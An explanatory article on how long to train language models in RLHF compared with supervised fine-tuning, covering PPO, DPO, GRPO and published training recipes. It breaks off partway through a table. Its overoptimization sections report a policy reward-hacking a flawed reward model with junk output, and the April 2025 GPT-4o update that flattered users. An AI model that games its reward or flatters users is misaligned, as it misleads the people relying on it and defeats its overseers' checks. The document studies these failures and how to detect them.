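# How long to train in RLHF: epochs, steps and stopping points compared with supervised fine-tuning

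## What is repeated in supervised fine-tuning and in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which answers are better. Before RLHF, developers pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. They then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers to example prompts.

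SFT trains repeatedly on a fixed set of answers, and its length is the number of epochs, or full passes over the dataset. In RLHF, the model repeatedly writes new answers throughout training, and a second model scores them. There is no fixed set of answers to pass over, so papers count steps, episodes, rounds and sometimes, confusingly, epochs.

### The three stages

Much later work builds on a three-stage recipe from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarize Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions to train the InstructGPT models. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this was the accepted recipe around the time ChatGPT came out.

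In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those answers.

In the second stage people compare answers that models have written, and the developers train a reward model on the comparisons. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer and a rejected one, its loss is

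$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r is the score. The gap between two scores therefore stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer to the second: a gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means about 73%.

RLHF uses a reward model to score answers because, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, people cannot supply enough feedback before every update of the language model. InstructGPT's labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, while its reinforcement learning run needed scores for 256,000 answers.

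A reward model only partly agrees with people. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization work with open models. Its largest reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters, picked the summary that people had preferred in about 69% of validation pairs, and its smallest did so in about 63%. Researchers therefore call the score being optimized the proxy reward. They call a different score the gold reward if an experiment treats it as the truth.

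The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, now called the policy, starts as a copy of a fine-tuned model. It writes answers and is updated to earn higher scores. The early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update changes the policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on stored preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers generated during training. Because the pairs are a fixed dataset, developers measure DPO training in epochs. Huang and colleagues trained their DPO model for one epoch on 92,858 pairs.

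### One step of reinforcement learning

Each RL step starts by sampling a batch of prompts (512 in InstructGPT). The policy generates an answer to each one, sampling every token from its own probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a different answer the next time. The reward model then scores each answer. A prompt, its answer and the score make up one episode. Lambert points out that the whole answer counts as a single action, after which the episode ends, whereas an episode in most other uses of reinforcement learning is a long chain of actions.

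Next comes a deduction. The training program compares the probability that the policy gives to the answer with the probability that the starting model gives to it, and subtracts a penalty from the score:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π_RL is the policy, π_SFT is the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's.

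The penalty can be light. Suppose the policy has become 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 the answer loses 0.2 points of reward. A gap of 0.2 points corresponds to a preference of 55 to 45.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most reliable. When Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β, labelers gave poor ratings to the models with β at 0 and at 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. In practice, programs apply the penalty at every token but add the reward model's score only at the last token of the answer.

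Now the update. A further network, the value model, predicts how much reward an answer will earn, and the difference between what the answer earned and what the value model predicted is called the advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more probable and tokens with a negative one less. PPO restrains the change by tracking, for every token, the ratio ρ of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximizing

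$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε is commonly 0.2. Once a good token is 1.2 times as probable as before, the objective offers nothing for pushing it further, and likewise for a bad token that has fallen to 0.8 times its old probability.

The program splits the batch into minibatches and makes one update on each. It then discards the answers, draws new prompts, and starts the next step with the updated policy.

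RLHF training may also go over the same batch of answers several times before discarding it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to allow this. Earlier policy gradient methods made one update per sample, and repeating updates on the same data often wrecked the policy. In their tests on seven simulated robot tasks, scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and the version with no clipping or penalty scored −0.39. Each pass over the answers from a single RL step is an inner epoch. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the batch as a small dataset during this short time, so these passes do resemble SFT.

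Inner epochs make the training data stale. After a few passes, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers, so it is learning from text that it would now generate in different proportions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that clipping limits the damage but does not remove the mismatch. The best number of passes seems to depend on the setup. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used one, two or four inner epochs in different experiments and reported that more of them typically made training more stable.

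Clipping and the KL penalty both hold the policy back, but clipping only limits how much the policy changes from the start of the current step. A policy can stay within that limit at every step and still change a lot over hundreds of steps, and only the KL penalty measures that total change.

### InstructGPT's numbers

InstructGPT dates from 2022 and its scale is typical of that time, but Ouyang and colleagues published enough numbers to follow every stage of training. The update counts below are calculated from their dataset and batch sizes for the 6-billion-parameter model.

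| Run | Training prompts | Passes over the prompts | Where the answers come from | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12,725 | 16 | People wrote them once | about 6,400 |
| Starting model for RL | 12,725 | 2 | The same human answers | about 800 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 1 | Models wrote them, people ranked them | about 520 |
| PPO | 31,144 | about 8 | The policy writes new ones each time | about 4,000 |

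The developers used the SFT model trained for 16 epochs, a number they tuned by search, as the supervised baseline. They started PPO from a separate model, which they made by fine-tuning pretrained GPT-3 on the SFT data for only two epochs, with some pretraining text mixed in.

The PPO run lasted 256,000 episodes, or 500 RL steps of 512 episodes each. At each step, the program divided the batch into 8 minibatches of 64 and went through them in a single inner epoch, for about 4,000 updates in all. Each answer was therefore used in exactly one update and then discarded.

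In the SFT run, the model was trained on each prompt 16 times with the same human answer, and every pass pushed it toward the same words. After enough passes, memorizing those words becomes the surest way to lower the loss further. In the PPO run, the policy also saw each prompt about 8 times, but it wrote a new answer each time and the update depended on how that answer scored, so there was no stored answer to memorize. The reward model, including any errors it contains, stayed fixed across all 256,000 episodes.

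The SFT run had more updates than the PPO run, but this comparison is not very informative. Each PPO update also included pretraining text, eight examples for every episode, which the developers added because reinforcement learning alone had made the models worse on some public benchmarks. Updates also differ in size. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), SFT took 1,024 steps, one pass over 262,144 examples, and PPO took about 420 steps with the same batch size of 256. But the learning rate, which scales each update, was ten times smaller for the policy in PPO.

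### Four ways to train for longer

So "more training" can mean at least four things.

In SFT, the only way to train longer is to run more epochs, which repeat existing answers without adding new data. The same is true of the reward model and DPO, where more epochs repeat existing comparisons.

With more inner epochs, the program trains on the answers from one RL step more times before discarding them. The policy learns more from each batch, so fewer answers need to be written and scored, but the data grows staler with each pass. InstructGPT used one inner epoch. Huang and colleagues used four, as did *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) in a set of small experiments with batches of 192 answers.

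When most people ask how long to run RLHF, they mean how many RL steps to take. In each additional step, the policy generates new answers, and the same reward model scores them. Additional steps therefore do not run out of new data as additional epochs do, but the human judgements behind the scores stay the same.

In each additional round, developers collect new comparisons from people, retrain the reward model on them and optimize the policy again. This is the only one of these ways that adds human information. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to their labelers and retraining on everything collected so far. Ouyang and colleagues describe the second and third stages as a loop that can run continuously, though in practice most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading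 models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds, in recipes whose full details their developers no longer publish.

The terms for these counts vary from paper to paper, and misreading one can cause an error of several hundredfold. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gives the length of a reinforcement learning run as 8 epochs. *REBEL* (2024) lists two settings for PPO, "train epochs: 1" and "num epochs: 4". The first apparently counts passes over the prompts, and the second counts inner epochs. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) reports one epoch over 200 PPO episodes with 512 answers in a batch, so an "episode" there is probably a whole RL step and cannot be a single answer. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) has one setup in which each iteration covers the entire dataset, which ran for two iterations, and another that works in batches of 32.

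The safest way to compare two runs is to count the answers the policy generated and the number of times each answer was used in training. Huang and colleagues trained for a million episodes on 116,722 prompts, or about 8.6 passes over the prompts, which is nearly the same as InstructGPT's 8. But their policy generated four times as many answers and was trained on each of them four times, so its updates processed about 4 million answers, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT.

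### Overfitting and overoptimization

Training for too long can do harm in two ways, and the standard safeguard against one of them is nearly useless against the other.

A model overfits when it improves on its training data but gets worse, by the same measure, on held-out data. To detect this, developers set aside part of the dataset before training. They also save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, so they can return to an earlier one if the held-out results get worse.

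In overoptimization, the policy raises the proxy reward while the true quality of its answers falls. The reward also rises on held-out prompts. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls this a problem of measurement rather than generalization.

A held-out split of prompts can fail to reveal that the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Suppose raters slightly preferred long, confident answers and the reward model learned that preference. The policy then learns to write long answers that express no doubt. These score well on almost any prompt, including unseen ones, so the reward rises on both training and held-out prompts and no gap opens between them. In SFT, a held-out example includes a human-written answer to compare against, but in RLHF the same reward model used in training scores the replies to held-out prompts.

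Held-out prompts are still useful in RLHF. A policy that sees the same prompts eight times could overfit to them, and the 16,185 validation prompts that Ouyang and colleagues set aside could reveal this. Detecting overoptimization, though, requires scoring the answers with something other than the reward model used in training. People can rate them, but this is slow and expensive. Controlled experiments often use a large reward model as the ground truth. As the policy moves away from its starting point, this gold reward typically rises and then falls, while the proxy reward used in training keeps rising.

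*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports both failures. The reward model overfitted so readily that the researchers trained it for only one epoch, at a low learning rate. When they then ran PPO against it, the policy soon produced strings of empty lines, random characters and unfinished word endings. The reward model scored these highly, and reward and KL divergence rose sharply together. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward through a flaw in the reward instead of by doing the task. Limiting the reward model to one epoch had dealt with its overfitting, but it still had flaws that the policy could exploit.

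Anyone who read those summaries would have noticed the problem immediately, but subtler problems can get past testing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they wrote, then withdrew it three days later. Lambert, citing OpenAI's account, writes that a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards. The new model did well on offline benchmarks, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers had said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have blocked the release.

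A checkable reward replaces the reward model with a program, such as a test suite or an answer-key check. This removes the errors of a learned reward model, but a policy can still exploit a weak test. Another partial remedy is to hold out comparisons instead of prompts. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting quirks that the first model learned from its half of the data. This method would miss a bias shared by all the raters, because both models would learn it and both scores would keep rising.

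## What developers' reports say about how long they train

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with 16 epochs of SFT and 500 steps of RL. Most later reports describe SFT stages of one or two epochs. The length of RL training varies far more, from about 100,000 episodes to a million.

The recipes below come from several kinds of developer. Meta described its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a preference dataset and the models Nvidia trained with it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that releases its data and code along with its models, published *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025). For *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, researchers trained their own versions of Olmo 3.

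| Recipe | Stage | Length | What the developers said about the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | SFT baseline | 16 epochs | They searched over epoch counts and picked the final model by reward-model score |
| | Reward model | 1 epoch | More epochs quickly overfitted |
| | PPO | 500 steps (256,000 episodes) | A run twice as long lost ground on two benchmarks |
| Llama 2-Chat (*Llama 2*) | SFT | 2 epochs | No reason given |
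| | Reward models | 1 epoch | Longer training could overfit |
| | PPO | 200–400 steps (about 102,000–205,000 episodes) | They stopped early, using held-out prompts |
| | Rounds | 5 versions | New comparisons kept improving the reward models |
| Summarization (Huang and colleagues) | SFT and reward model | 1 epoch each | They followed OpenAI's earlier setup |
| | PPO | about 1,950 steps (1,000,000 episodes) | They followed OpenAI's earlier setup |
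| *HelpSteer2* | SFT | 1,600 steps, "close to 2 epochs" | An earlier run on a smaller dataset had taken close to 4 |
| Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | SFT, then DPO | 8,500–9,000 SFT steps for the largest models, fewer for DPO | They suspected that the shorter DPO stage spared long-context skills |
| | Rounds | Several | Each improved model wrote better training data for the next |
| Tülu 3 (*Tulu 3*) | DPO | 1 epoch in the best trial | Three epochs scored lower |
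| Olmo 3, retrained (*WildTrace*) | SFT, DPO, RL | 2 epochs, 1 epoch, 450 steps | No reason given |

Developers publish recipes from runs that worked and rarely describe the runs they abandoned, so a reader can see that 400 steps produced a model worth releasing but not what 200 or 800 steps would have produced. Reports often omit other details too. Lambert writes that the literature on rejection sampling, a method Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, does not properly document which prompts to use, how to select a reward model or how to order the stages. OpenAI's summarization run lasted a million episodes, but its training set held only 116,722 posts, so Huang and colleagues had to make what they call an educated guess that the program reshuffled the posts and went through them again.

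The few reports that compare one length with another are therefore worth more than the rest of the table.

### Longer runs of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues also trained their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, on three random seeds for 512,000 episodes, twice their normal length. The model at first did better than GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2, two reading-comprehension benchmarks, but fell slightly below it on both as training went on.

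Neither benchmark was part of the reward, so the drop looks like forgetting rather than overoptimization. The extra steps seem to have weakened abilities that the reward model did not measure. The comparison also does not include labelers' ratings, so people may still have preferred the longer-trained model's answers. The researchers do not say that this result led them to choose 256,000 episodes.

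A heavier KL penalty did not stop the forgetting. In separate runs without pretraining text, the researchers raised the penalty coefficient β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. The drops in benchmark performance remained, and the reward on validation prompts fell sharply. Mixing in updates on pretraining text worked once those updates had enough weight. But the 512,000-episode run already included them at their normal weight and still fell below GPT-3, so at that weight they seem to have delayed the forgetting without preventing it.

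Using eight pretraining examples per episode also doubled the training time. Preliminary tests with 32 examples suggested that human ratings could go higher, but training took several times as long as with eight, so the researchers settled on eight as a compromise. Computing requirements probably influenced many of the training lengths in the table, though few reports mention them.

Starting PPO from a model with two epochs of SFT instead of one barely changed the final results. The reward model was far more sensitive to the number of epochs. A second epoch quickly overfitted it and visibly worsened its validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. One reason may be that a single epoch already repeats answers. Labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the training program turned each ranking into pairs, so one answer could appear in up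 to eight comparisons.

The researchers also used the reward model to decide how long to run SFT. For comparison with InstructGPT, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks with instructions. They periodically had the model answer validation prompts and scored the answers with the reward model. The score levelled off after about 400,000 training examples, so they concluded that further training was unlikely to improve human ratings. They kept the checkpoint with the highest score, at 896,000 examples.

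Using a reward model this way is fair because nobody had optimized the FLAN model against it. PPO trains the model to raise that same score, so the score is no longer an independent check. Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings to choose among PPO runs with different learning rates.

### A copied length

Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one million episodes, the same number OpenAI used in its summarization work. They ran four random seeds for each size and used one learning rate throughout. Their work therefore tests, though not by design, whether a training length that suits one model suits another.

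At the largest model size, GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. In two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models, it preferred the policy's summaries less than 20% of the time. The KL divergence from the starting model reached about 50 nats in one of these runs and 85 in the other, and one of the policies ran words together without spaces. Yet both runs had higher total reward, even after the KL penalty was deducted.

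All these runs used the same number of episodes, so that number cannot explain the difference by itself. The reward models also differed in quality, with the largest agreeing with GPT-3.5 on about 77% of pairs and the smallest on about 40%, which is worse than chance. A million episodes of training against such a weak reward model gives a policy plenty of time to get worse. Huang and colleagues did not test the cause separately, and shorter runs of the small models might have ended before the damage occurred. Still, a step count taken from another project's paper may not suit a different reward model.

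### Llama 2-Chat's five versions

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta put most of its effort into collecting new comparisons and relatively little into long training runs. *Llama 2* reports that the model trained for two epochs on 27,540 human-written SFT examples. The researchers then checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones. They stopped collecting SFT data and moved the annotators to comparing answers, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million comparisons.

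Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches. As they accumulated, it retrained its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained a new version of the chat model against them, producing five versions in all (RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5). Before each new version, annotators compared answers from the latest chat models, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly once the chat model produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

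Up to the fourth version of its chat model, Meta used only rejection sampling. The latest model generated several answers to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned on the one that a reward model scored highest, as it would on a human-written answer. As in PPO, the answers come from the model itself, but they are all generated before fine-tuning starts, so the dataset is fixed, as in SFT. After the fourth version, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling model. For rejection sampling, Meta generated answers only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on them.

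According to *Llama 2*, each version started again from the base model, so training did not accumulate over the five rounds, though earlier rounds could still affect later ones through the data. The third version, which trained only on samples from the second, was worse at writing rhyming poems. After that, Meta also included the best samples from all earlier versions. The researchers report a considerable improvement but give no figures.

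Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 steps, each a single pass over 512 answers. A step took about 330 seconds on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a full run took roughly 18 to 37 hours. Meta used evaluations on held-out prompts for early stopping. With this method, developers periodically test the current policy on prompts it has not trained on, and end the run or return to an earlier checkpoint when the results stop improving.

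*Llama 2* does not name the measure where it gives this rule, which matters because scores from the training reward models would miss most flaws in those models. When choosing among candidate models in each round, the researchers first looked at scores from their latest reward models because this was cheap and fast. They validated the major versions with human ratings.

Meta also scored the same policies with a second reward model, trained on a range of public preference data, as Anthropic had done in its test with split preference data. Meta saw no divergence between the two models' scores and suggested that regularly updating its reward models may have prevented it. In the next batch of annotation, people also compared each new version's answers with the previous version's, at no extra cost to Meta.

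The choice of judge changed the results. Meta's own reward models favoured Llama 2-Chat over ChatGPT by a wider margin than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still gave it a win rate above 60%. Human raters, working with a different and larger set of prompts, preferred the largest model in 36% of comparisons and rated 31.5% as ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that had a winner. The different prompts and treatment of ties make these figures hard to compare exactly, but they show why a developer would not want to rely only on its own reward model's scores when deciding to stop a run or release a model.

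### Llama 3, HelpSteer2 and Tülu 3

By 2024 several developers had replaced PPO with DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset, so deciding how long to train again meant choosing a number of epochs and a learning rate.

Meta also trained Llama 3 over several rounds, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how each round's improved model generated coding examples for the next. Training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own coding answers did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the answers through code checkers and unit tests and had the model revise the ones that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and corrected in this way. Another round therefore helps only if it adds information the model did not already have, which in this case came from the test results.

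In Llama 3, DPO took fewer optimizer steps than SFT. Using only short texts in SFT badly hurt the model's ability to handle long documents, but using only short texts in DPO did not, provided that the SFT model was already good at long-context tasks. The researchers suspected that the smaller number of steps explained the difference, but they did not test this with a longer DPO run.

*HelpSteer2* shows that an epoch count can be ambiguous. Nvidia's researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on 100,000 conversations for 1,600 steps with a batch size of 384. That makes 614,400 training examples, which would be about six epochs if each conversation were one example, but the researchers call it close to two. They were apparently counting each model reply as an example, since the conversations averaged 2.88 replies each and 614,400 divided by 288,000 replies is about 2.1.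 In an earlier run on a smaller public dataset, they trained for close to four epochs and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps. The resulting model was weak, which they blamed on the uneven quality of the answers, so they replaced the data.

Tülu 3 is the one recipe here with a direct comparison of epochs in preference training. Ai2 tried several settings on an early version of the model, using a public dataset called UltraFeedback. The best results came from length-normalized DPO, which divides each answer's log-probability term by the answer's length so that long answers gain less of an advantage. *Tulu 3* gives these average scores across a set of benchmarks, all with the same batch size and the same β of 5:

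| Training | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | – | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |

At the higher learning rate, three epochs left the model worse than before preference training. Training for three epochs at a fifth of that rate avoided most of the drop, so the right number of epochs depends on how far each update moves the model. These results come from one dataset and one early model. The smaller gaps in the table may be noise, but the 3.9-point gap between one epoch and three is less likely to be.

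UltraFeedback has four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Ai2 also tried forming more pairs from these answers, which enlarged the dataset to 383,000 comparisons without new prompts. The average result hardly changed, and scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. Adding new prompts did improve results. For DPO, then, new pairings of old answers seem to help little more than extra epochs. Ai2's final dataset for its 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 comparisons.

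### Olmo 3 and checkable rewards

*Olmo 3* describes two kinds of model that Ai2 later trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning: Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 trained a third kind, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without SFT or DPO.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), an outside study of 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, reports that DPO for the 7-billion-parameter Think model used about 200,000 pairs. The model's RL stage drew on about 105,000 prompts, with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. When a program checks the answers, there is less need to keep the policy near text that a reward model can judge, but dropping the penalty also removes one of the limits on how far a long run can move the policy.

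The algorithm was a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt in a step. Each answer's advantage is how far its score is above or below the group's average, so GRPO doesn't need the value model that PPO uses. When every answer in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens with very easy and very hard prompts, which still take up time in each step, and the easy ones should become more common as the policy improves. The number of passes over the prompts can therefore overstate how much the policy has learned from them.

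*WildTrace* trained an Olmo 3 model with GRPO for 450 steps, with eight answers per prompt, to test whether anyone could tell which prompts the model had trained on. For its examples of training data, it used only prompts whose answers had at some point received a non-zero advantage.

The study also used two epochs of SFT and one of DPO, which were its own choices and may differ from Ai2's. The DPO run used the same β, batch size and single epoch as the best trial in *Tulu 3*, but twice the learning rate, which suggests that developers reuse settings from earlier projects. The learning rate for SFT was 80 times higher than for DPO or GRPO, so the number of steps in each stage is a poor guide to which stage changed the model most.

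Ai2 later released 3.1 versions of its RL-Zero models for mathematics and code, trained for more steps than the first versions, so it evidently did not consider the first stopping points final. Research groups have since trained with checkable rewards for thousands of steps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The recipes so far describe models at release. ChatGPT's developers also have to decide, every few months, whether to replace a model that people already use with a retrained one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of such a decision going wrong. The company published it about a week after releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o.

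OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, its staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine the promising ones in a single model. Reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the memory feature seemed to make the problem worse in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first post, had attributed the sycophancy to too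 much focus on short-term feedback.

The offline evaluations before the release included tests of behaviour, and their results looked good. So did the results of A/B tests with a small number of users. But one measure in such tests is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this kind of feedback had just become a reward signal. That measure shared a weakness with the reward, because a model that had learned to please raters would do well on both.

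The expert testers who had found the model slightly off were not looking for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and decided to launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI started to restore the earlier version.

OpenAI's account describes a change in the mix of rewards. It gives no number of steps and does not compare earlier checkpoints with later ones, so it does not support the conclusion that the model was trained for too long. A shorter run with the same mix might have produced a milder version of the same behaviour, or one just as bad. The account gives much better evidence about the signals used to decide on a release. The model did well on two kinds of measurement, although some experienced testers had doubts about it. OpenAI has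 since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

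## Experiments on the number of epochs in supervised and reward-model training

InstructGPT's developers saw held-out loss get worse after about one epoch for both their SFT baseline and their reward model, a sign of overfitting. They therefore trained the reward model for only one epoch, but still trained the SFT baseline for 16. Later experiments mostly support both decisions.

### How developers set the length of SFT

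Developers have to plan the length of an SFT run before it starts because the learning rate usually falls as training proceeds. Ouyang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowered the rate to 10% of its initial value, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. Early updates therefore change the model more than late ones. After the run, developers keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out data.

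The best number of epochs and the best learning rate depend on each other, so developers search over both. For InstructGPT, OpenAI tried seven learning rates on the smaller models and five on the largest. It chose the number of epochs by geometric search, which tries values that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

A checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the end of a short one because its learning rate has decayed less. After 4 epochs of a 16-epoch cosine schedule, the learning rate is still about 87% of its initial value, whereas a run planned for 4 epochs would already have made its final small updates at a low learning rate. Training a separate model for each length therefore gives better evidence than comparing checkpoints from a single run.

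### Rising loss and better answers

InstructGPT's SFT models reached their lowest held-out loss after one epoch, but training them for longer still improved their reward-model scores and human ratings. The researchers concluded that the reward model's score predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did, and used it to choose the final SFT models.

Loss can rise without a drop in quality because it depends on the probability that the model gives to one particular written answer. Suppose a held-out answer has ten tokens, and the model's most likely token matches the human's at nine of them. Early in training, the model gives the human's token a probability of 0.7 at those nine places and 0.1 at the tenth, for an average loss of 0.55. After more epochs the model is more confident, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.0001, for an average loss of 1.02. The model's most likely tokens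 are still the same, and it samples them more often when it generates text. The loss has nearly doubled because of a single token, where the model gives a higher probability to another word that may be just as good.

Choosing a checkpoint by its reward-model score brings the proxy reward into SFT. The score only selects among a few candidates here, but a flaw in the reward model can still change which one is chosen. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between long answers to questions. Among answers to the same question, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Selecting with such a model could favor the checkpoint that writes the longest answers. Ouyang and colleagues also had human ratings, which makes their result more convincing than reward-model scores alone would.

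In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found the same divergence between loss and quality with far less data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, or about 750,000 tokens. With 32 examples per batch, this took fewer than 500 updates. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and liked LIMA's at least as much in 65% of cases.

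During training, the researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on 2,000 held-out answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They also had ChatGPT grade the model's own answers from 1 to 6. Perplexity rose as training went on, normally a sign of a worse model, but the grades rose too. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints by hand, using 50 held-out prompts, and settled on ones from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

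This is weak evidence for a general rule. The 50 prompts came from the same group of researchers who wrote 200 of the training prompts, and the grader was a language model. The learning rate also fell linearly over 15 epochs, so it was still between 70% and 40% of its initial value at the chosen checkpoints. LIMA therefore does not show how a run planned for 5 or 10 epochs would have turned out.

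Zhou and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models, with the same settings, on sets of Stack Exchange answers that differed in size by up to 16 times. The grades ChatGPT gave the models' responses hardly changed with the amount of data, but they rose when the training data had more varied prompts or better answers. The researchers took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If that is right, a small set of examples repeated several times could be enough.

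### Repeating long reasoning examples

Reasoning models learn from much longer examples, whose chain of thought (the written-out working before the final answer) can run to thousands of tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) collects the epoch counts that developers had reported for this training. Olmo 3 was trained for 2 epochs on more than 2 million examples, DeepSeek-R1 for 2 or 3 epochs, and s1 and LIMO, two 2025 research models, for 5 and 15 respectively. The developers mostly reported these numbers as part of a training recipe, without testing alternatives.

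Kopiczko and colleagues ran that test. They started from pretrained versions of three models and trained them on examples from Olmo 3's SFT data, none longer than 10,000 tokens. Every run in the main comparison made 51,200 updates, with one example per update. The runs ranged from 51,200 different examples seen once each to 400 examples seen 128 times each. Each run had its own complete learning-rate schedule. They used the learning rate that worked best for a single epoch in all the runs, which if anything favoured the single epoch.

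They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. The number in brackets is training token accuracy, the percentage of tokens in a sample of the training answers that match the model's top prediction.

| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
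|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 (75.7) | 15.0 (76.6) | 8.4 (76.6) |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 (78.8) | 18.9 (79.4) | 16.2 (81.5) |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 (84.1) | 25.4 (84.2) | 21.8 (88.5) |
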